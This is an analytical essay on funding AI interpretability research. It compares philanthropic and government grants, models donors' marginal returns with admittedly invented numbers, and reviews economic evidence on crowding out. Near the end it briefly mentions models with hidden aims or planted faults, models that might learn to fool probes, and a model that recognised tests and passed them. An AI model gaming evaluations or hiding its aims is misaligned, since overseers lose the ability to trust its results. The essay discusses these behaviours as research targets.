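Philanthropic funds and governments pay for much of the work that companies leave undone. Their main programmes cover AI safety in general, and interpretability receives only part of the money.

| Funder | Programme | Amount | Place of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Call for technical AI safety proposals, 2025 | About $40M planned | Several of 21 topics, including probes and interpretability benchmarks |
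| Schmidt Sciences | AI safety science awards, 2025 | $10M for 27 projects | Some of the projects |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | The Alignment Project | £15M at launch in July 2025, £27M by February 2026 | One research area among many |
| US National Science Foundation | National Deep Inference Fabric, from 2024 | $9M | The whole purpose |

These grants total about $95 million at $1.35 to the pound, less than half of the $207 million that Goodfire alone has raised. That total overstates philanthropic funding for interpretability, because much of the money goes to other kinds of safety research. Some may also be counted twice, since Schmidt Sciences contributes to the Alignment Project. But Goodfire's money has to pay for sales and product development too, and the grants go to people investors would not fund, such as a mathematician with no product in mind.

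Coefficient Giving has supported the field for longer than the table shows. In 2023 it recommended about $2.6 million for interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models and tools. Schmidt Sciences is the research charity of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Eric Schmidt has also invested in Goodfire, so he funds interpretability through both gifts and investments, which go to different work.

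The Alignment Project mixes public and private funding. The UK government runs it, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among its first partners, and OpenAI promised $7.5 million in February 2026. By pooling their money, the companies can fund research that would not be worth funding alone because its results are free to all. Their contributions are tiny compared with their revenues and could end at any time, but they show that companies will pay for some work whose benefits they can't keep to themselves.

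The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by David Bau of Northeastern University, gives researchers remote access to the internals of large open models that their universities couldn't afford to run. This open tool has no commercial buyer because its users are mostly academics with little money, and what they learn benefits everyone.

Many of the recipients are small. Timaeus began in 2023 with a little over $140,000 from donors on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. That sum would barely pay one researcher at a large AI company. Neuronpedia has also relied on grants from donors concerned about AI safety, though companies use it to show their own work. Transluce keeps its independence by refusing OpenAI's money, so its donors pay the salaries for an inspection that OpenAI will also find useful.

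The US government could become a much larger funder. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the military research agency, but named no sum. The Federation of American Scientists memo also gives no figure. If the White House listed interpretability as a strategic priority in its research plan, its budget office could tell agencies to ask Congress for the money. The memo suggests funding methods such as grants, prizes and tax credits, both for companies that do the research and for those that adopt interpretable AI. It also suggests that agencies become the first buyers of interpretability platforms, and that the government sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for security weaknesses in particular systems.

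The memo's ideas include an advance market commitment, which would provide the missing buyer. Under such a commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if someone develops it. Donors and governments used one to encourage production of vaccines for poor countries. It works well for vaccines because a trial can show whether they protect people. For a method that detects hidden aims, the government would have to write the test first, perhaps using models with planted faults like those in AuditBench. A company could then win the contract with a tool that finds planted faults but misses natural ones. The memo suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start work on measures of interpretability.

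## How much does another philanthropic dollar add if alignment is easy, and if it is hard?

A donor who finds research that companies leave undone still needs to know how much good her next dollar would do there. That depends on how much money the research already gets, how much of her grant would displace other funding, and how valuable the results would be if alignment is easy and if it is hard. A simple formula combines guesses about these factors and shows which matter most.

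### The value of one more grant

Suppose funders have so far spent *R* million dollars on one kind of research. A common way to model the good it has done is

*V* = *a* · ln(*R*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is larger for more valuable research. On this curve every doubling of spending adds the same amount, about 0.69*a*. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar does ten times as much good in the field that has had a tenth of the money.

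The next million dollars adds about *a*/*R*, the slope of the curve. If a share *δ* of a grant pays for work that someone else would have funded, only the rest adds to the total, so a small grant adds

(1 − *δ*) · *a*/*R*

per $1 million. Here *a* covers importance and tractability, 1/*R* covers neglectedness, and 1 − *δ* corrects for displacement. The donor does the calculation for both worlds and takes the average:

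value = *p* · (value if alignment is easy) + (1 − *p*) · (value if alignment is hard)

where *p* is the probability that alignment is easy.

Returns usually diminish because researchers start with the most promising projects, but that doesn't mean they diminish logarithmically. The case for a logarithm comes from problems whose difficulty nobody knows. In a series of posts on choosing research priorities, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of working on such a problem often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested.

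Suppose a reliable test for hidden aims will cost somewhere between $10 million and $10 billion to develop, and the true cost is equally likely to fall in each doubling within that range. There are about ten doublings, so each has about a 10% chance of producing the test. But going from $20 million to $40 million costs $20 million, while going from $2 billion to $4 billion costs $2 billion. The chance of success per dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the money already spent, as *a*/*R* is to *R*. If the test would be worth 69 units of good, each doubling adds an expected 6.9 units, which corresponds to *a* = 10.

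### Where the logarithm fails

A post from the Global Priorities Project points out that nobody can give every possible doubling the same probability, because the probabilities would add up to more than one. The range has to end somewhere, and the logarithm is only an approximation inside it. The logarithm is also wrong for a problem that combines an unknown part with a large, predictable one. Suppose an audit works only after researchers have labelled every component of a frontier model, and the labelling costs $100 million. The first $99 million then buys no audit. The formula assigns the highest value to the earliest dollars, so it would mislead a donor with $1 million unless she expected others to supply the rest.

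Each extra dollar can even add more than the last. *Concave and convex altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that familiar rules of thumb, such as preferring neglected causes, fail in such cases. Reverse-engineering a neural network might be an example. If a behaviour depends on ten random neurons, raising the share of neurons that researchers can read from 70% to 80% raises the chance of reading all ten from 3% to 11%, but going from 90% to 100% raises it from 35% to 100%. If each step cost the same, a donor would do better to help a well-funded effort finish than to start a small one. The last steps probably cost much more than the first, which would make returns diminish again, but nobody has measured how much more.

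Logarithmic returns are therefore a reasonable default assumption for a donor choosing among small grants in a field with many separate projects, but a poor guide to whether a single ambitious project is worth starting.

### An example with invented numbers

This example compares product-facing interpretability with assurance interpretability. All the numbers are invented, and spending is in millions of dollars. The last row shows what happens if companies begin to pay for assurance too.

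| Research | Already spent (*R*) | Displacement (*δ*) | *a* if easy | *a* if hard | Next $1M if easy | Next $1M if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product-facing | 200 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Assurance | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| Assurance, if companies buy it | 200 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

Product-facing work has the same *a* whether alignment is easy or hard, because customers benefit from better products. Assurance has a small value if alignment is easy, since some people would pay to learn, for example, whether AI systems are sentient. Its value is large if alignment is hard, because it might help prevent a catastrophe. A product-facing grant is worth 0.3 × 1/200 = 0.0015, and if alignment is hard, an assurance grant is worth 0.9 × 10/20 = 0.45.

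A grant for assurance research adds 300 times as much as one for product-facing research if alignment is hard, and six times as much if alignment is easy. In the easy case, assurance research is worth only a fifth as much as product-facing research, but it has had a tenth of the money, and three times as much of each grant is additional. So the argument that companies would fund interpretability anyway doesn't give a donor a reason to prefer product-facing work, even if she is certain that alignment is easy. It may give her a reason to leave the field, because an assurance grant then achieves only 0.009, a fiftieth of what it achieves if alignment is hard, and she may know of a better use for the money.

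If the donor thinks the easy world is 90% likely, an assurance grant is worth 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.053. About 85% of that value comes from the hard world, which she considers unlikely. With these numbers, and if displacement stayed at 10%, another dollar for assurance would do more good than a dollar of product-facing work until donors had raised total spending on assurance from $20 million to about $700 million.

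It probably wouldn't stay there. Once companies have spent $180 million on assurance themselves and would cover 80% of whatever a donor offers to fund, the value of her grant falls 45-fold in both worlds. Product-facing work then wins if

0.0002*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) < 0.0015

which means that the easy world has to be more than about 87% likely.

If the donor's probability that alignment is easy falls from 90% to 50%, the value of an assurance grant rises about fourfold, whereas a change in what companies pay for can reduce it by a factor of 45. In this example, people debating these grants would learn more by finding out whether companies have begun to pay for assurance than by arguing about how hard alignment is.

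The two questions are also connected, because companies are more likely to pay after visible failures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and companies don't buy assurance, a 5% chance that it is hard and visible failures make companies pay, and a 5% chance that it is hard but the failures stay hidden. An assurance grant is then worth about 0.031, and 72% of that value comes from the case where the failures stay hidden.

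### Does public money drive out private money?

The displacement rates in the example are guesses, and no study has measured them for interpretability. The nearest evidence comes from decades of economic studies comparing government research funding with companies' own spending.

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe a company that ranks its possible research projects by expected profit and funds them in order until the next one isn't worth the cost of the money. A public grant for a project above that cutoff pays for research the company would have done anyway, so only grants for projects below it add research directly. A grant can also increase private spending by making the company's other projects more profitable, through training its staff or paying for equipment the projects share.

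Agencies ought to choose projects that would benefit the public a lot and the company little. But officials who want a high success rate are tempted to choose projects that look promising, which tend to be the ones companies would have funded anyway. Similarly, a donor who wants to show results within a year will favour interpretability projects with quick, visible uses, which are the ones most likely to interest a product team.

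Of the 33 sets of results that David and colleagues reviewed, 11 showed public money replacing private money on balance. This was true of 9 of the 19 from studies of individual firms or smaller units, but only 2 of the 14 from studies of whole industries or countries. The wider studies may find replacement less often because they capture benefits that spread between firms. But governments and companies may also be responding to the same scientific opportunity, so their spending would rise together even if neither affected the other. The reviewers declined to draw an overall conclusion because the studies covered such different programmes, periods and countries.

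Later researchers looked for public money whose destination depended partly on luck. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Committees score grant applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a research area that happens to have more of them above it gets extra money almost at random. Azoulay and colleagues counted the patents that companies filed in the same area, including patents that cited no NIH-funded work, so the count would also reflect any fall in companies' other inventions.

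Ten million dollars of extra NIH money led to about 2.7 more private patents. If the grants had only replaced company research, the increase would have been around zero. The standard error is about 1.4, so a true effect close to zero is hard to rule out. A second estimate, which used all the variation in funding instead of only the windfalls, was 3.2 and much more precise, but it is more vulnerable to bias because NIH may send money where discoveries are coming anyway. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

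More patents don't necessarily mean more spending, however. Azoulay and colleagues point out that companies might file more patents while investing less, if they hire NIH-trained researchers or waste less money on dead ends. That could please a donor who cares about results, but a donor who hopes her grant will persuade companies to enlarge their interpretability teams would learn little from the patent counts.

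Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, measured research spending directly, in industries across the mostly rich OECD countries and in French firms. They used predicted changes in defence research budgets to separate the effect of government money from governments' tendency to back industries that are already growing. A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. A study of US states by Gianluca Pallante and two colleagues, summarised in ITIF's *Fact of the Week*, found a much smaller response to military research money, of 1.1% to 1.4% for a 10% increase.

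These percentages don't transfer directly to interpretability. Suppose companies spend $180 million on it and donors spend $20 million. A 10% increase in donations is $2 million. If companies responded as they did in the OECD study, they would spend 5% more, or $9 million, which is $4.50 for every donated dollar. The figures for US states would imply about $1 for every donated dollar. Either response is hard to believe for a grant to a small nonprofit. The calculation mainly shows that the result depends on the mix of public and private money in the field.

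Defence research also differs because a government that funds work on a new aircraft may later buy the aircraft, so companies can take the contract as a sign of future demand. Philanthropists don't buy interpretability products. The advance market commitment in the Federation of American Scientists memo would be closer to a defence contract, because it would promise a purchase.

NIH grants are a better comparison, since they mostly pay academics to do basic research that companies can use. David and colleagues describe a study by Toole in which public basic research raised drug companies' spending, but only after six to eight years. A lag that long would be a serious problem for donors who expect powerful AI within a few years. The drug industry is also mature and depends on patents, so it may respond differently from AI companies, which often keep improvements secret.

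The evidence suggests that public money displaces less private money in basic research than in projects close to a product, and it doesn't support a general rule that public money drives out private money. This fits the invented figures in that displacement is lower for assurance (0.1) than for product-facing work (0.7), but it doesn't fit their size. If the second figure is badly wrong and each donated dollar draws in another 50 cents from companies (*δ* = −0.5), the next $1 million of product-facing work would be worth 0.0075, five times as much as before. That is still less than assurance is worth in the easy world, as long as companies aren't paying for assurance.

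### Competition for researchers

The formula counts a dollar of extra spending as a dollar of extra research. That would be roughly right if the money bought computers, but interpretability funding mostly pays researchers, and there are few of them. A grant that hires one away from another lab may raise salaries without adding much research.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research funding raised scientists' pay significantly, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of qualified people changes slowly. The effect was especially strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depends heavily on defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher salaries also affect some of the evidence for crowding in, because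 companies have to spend more to keep the same staff, and a study that counts their spending will record this as extra private research.

A more recent paper, *Defensive Hiring*, estimates how readily inventors move into a field when its rewards rise. It links patents from 1970 to 2019 to the stock-market value of the inventions. A 1% rise in the average value of a field's patents attracted only 0.14% more inventors. The response fell from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards.

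As a rough illustration, suppose salaries behave the same way. A 10% rise in pay would bring in 1.4% more researchers and increase the total wage bill by about 11.5%. Only about an eighth of the new money would pay for additional people, and the rest would go to raises for existing researchers. With the more recent figure of 0.07% more researchers for each 1% rise in pay, the share for additional people would be about a fifteenth.

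Interpretability is probably more open than that. It is a young field, newcomers can run useful experiments on small open models, and Anthropic has invited neuroscientists to switch to it. If a 10% rise in pay attracted 20% more researchers, over 60% of the new money would go to extra researchers. None of the evidence is specific to AI, so a donor can't know which figure is closer. Whatever the true figure, the shortage of researchers probably reduces the value of product-facing and assurance grants by similar proportions. It therefore does little to change which of the two is better, but it makes both look worse beside causes without such a shortage, like buying bed nets.

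The value of a new recruit also depends on what they would otherwise have done. In the invented example, if alignment is hard, $1 million of additional assurance work is worth 0.5, before any correction for displacement, and $1 million of additional product-facing work is worth 0.005. Hiring someone from a product team to do assurance work therefore gives up almost nothing in the hard world, while hiring an equally good researcher from another assurance project adds nothing overall. A nonprofit that raises a large grant and recruits from other nonprofits may do less good than its growth suggests.

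Donors can avoid some of this by paying to train people instead of bidding for those who already have the skills. Training grants also displace some company spending, because companies that hire the trainees save on training costs. A grant still adds someone to the field if the student would otherwise have become a physicist, but it may not if she was already on her way to an AI company and uses the training to get a better job there.

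### Could the research do harm?

Interpretability might also help companies build more powerful AI sooner. This was the worry behind the comparison with rockets on LessWrong. A researcher who can see where a model wastes computation, or which training examples it learns most from, can use that knowledge to improve the next model. If alignment is hard, getting more capable models sooner leaves less time to work out how to align them. The benefits of interpretability might not outweigh that lost time.

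To include it, let *c* be the harm that $1 million of research does by speeding up AI. A grant is then worth

(1 − *δ*) · (*a*/*R* − *c*)

and the result is negative whenever *c* is larger than *a*/*R*. In the easy world *c* might be zero, or even negative for someone who wants useful AI sooner. Suppose that it is 0.01 in the hard world. Product-facing work has *a*/*R* = 0.005, so a grant for it does harm there, with a value of −0.0015. If the two worlds are equally likely, the good it does in the easy world and the harm in the hard world cancel exactly. Assurance work with the same *c* barely changes, from 0.45 to about 0.44. The harm would have to be fifty times larger to cancel its benefits.

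Displacement makes the problem worse, because a company can spend the money it saves. If a grant saves a product team 70% of a project's cost, the company may spend that money on training a larger model. Suppose each $1 million spent this way also does 0.01 of harm in the hard world. The product-facing grant would then be worth −0.0085 there, and a donor would need to think the easy world more than 85% likely to expect the grant to do good on average. Crowding in has the same drawback. Economists usually treat extra private research as a success, but a donor who fears advanced AI wouldn't want her grant to persuade companies to do more research that makes AI more powerful.

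The size of *c* is unclear. The LessWrong debate turned up no undisputed major example of interpretability improving models, and engineers have mostly improved them by adding data and computing power instead of by understanding them. That record is less reassuring about future tools, since a tool good enough to find a hidden aim could probably also find an ordinary inefficiency. Goodfire already sells interpretability as a way to train better models, so it at least expects the effect to be worth paying for.

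A lab that published nothing would not help competitors build stronger models, but it wouldn't help anyone make their models safer either. If it shared its methods only with the leading developers, it would be giving them to the companies best able to use them for capabilities. It is more practical to choose projects whose safety benefit is large compared with the likely speed-up in capabilities. Studying whether models can learn to fool a probe would do little to help a developer make its next model more capable, but a more efficient way to find the most useful training data would help a great deal. The training-data project is also the one a company would pay for, so a donor who avoids displacing company funding will avoid some of the harm as well.

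### What donors might do

Companies have so far mostly bought things other than assurance, so a donor who stopped funding interpretability now would be relying on a market that doesn't yet exist. If alignment is hard in a way that leaves no visible signs, that market may never appear. Some people on donor forums would leave interpretability to the market anyway. They argue that companies have already hired strong teams, that investors have put $207 million into Goodfire, and that a grant can't do much in a field that is about to have plenty of money. This would be a good policy if companies bought assurance on the same scale as products, because the next $1 million would then add very little in a world where alignment is easy.

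A less drastic policy is to fund only what companies omit. Coefficient Giving's way of judging neglectedness favors this approach, and the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends something similar to the US government. But a company may have dropped a line of research because the results were disappointing, as Google DeepMind's team did with much of its work on sparse autoencoders. In the formula, such a topic has a small *R* and a small *a*, and a donor who looks only at *R* will overestimate how much her money would add. She needs someone who can judge the research itself. That is expensive for a person giving a few thousand dollars, which is a reason to give through a fund.

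Other donors give extra weight to the worlds where their work would matter most. Anthropic comes close to this in its 2023 essay, where it hopes mechanistic interpretability will help in the medium-hard cases. In the invented example, a 10% chance of a hard world supplied 85% of the value of an assurance grant, which gives this policy some support. But research doesn't help most in the world where alignment is hardest, because in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario a better audit can only help to persuade people to stop development.

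Suppose that scenario makes up half of the hard world's probability and interpretability is worthless in it. The average *a* for the hard world then falls from 10 to 5. If companies are also buying assurance, interpretability still beats product-facing work at equal odds of an easy and a hard world, because *a* only has to be above 2.8. If the easy world is 80% likely, *a* has to be above 6.7, so product-facing work wins. A donor who assumes the worst would miss this difference. Nobody knows whether *a* is 10 or 1 either, so a donor can justify almost any grant by imagining a bad enough world in which it would help.

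Investing in startups is attractive because the donor may get the money back. The nearest public example is Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, for which Amodei gave a safety reason. Suppose a donor invests $1 million and expects to recover $900,000 on average, so her expected cost is $100,000. Even if 95% of her investment replaces money that another investor would have put in, it adds $50,000 of work, or 50 cents per dollar of expected cost. A grant for product-facing work in the example adds only 30 cents per dollar. She might also hope to influence the company by asking it to keep publishing its methods or to refuse to train on signals it uses as checks.

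Influence is the weaker part of the case. At the price of Goodfire's last round, $1 million buys about 0.08% of the company, and large investors who want a return will have more say. When demand for shares exceeds supply, her money may add nothing, since the company would have raised the same sum without her. Startups also change direction as they look for revenue. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity and later took billions from Microsoft. If an interpretability company moved in a similar direction, a small shareholder who cares about safety could do little about it.

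Finally, a donor could move her money to other safety work. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott don't tell philanthropists where to give in their 2025 critique of mechanistic interpretability, but their argument would justify this move. In terms of the formula, they think *a* is low for reverse-engineering. If it is low enough, even a neglected project isn't worth funding, and the money might do more good in tests of dangerous capabilities, security against model theft, or methods for limiting what an untrusted model can do.

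The best objection is that these alternatives have their own values of *R* and *δ*, and some look worse. Companies already pay for output testing because they need it to release products. A model that recognises tests can pass them, as Sonnet 4.5 did. A donor who moved all her money from interpretability to better output tests would be funding more of a method that can fail in the same way as the tests companies already run. She could accept Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument and still fund probes for deception, which don't require reverse-engineering the network.
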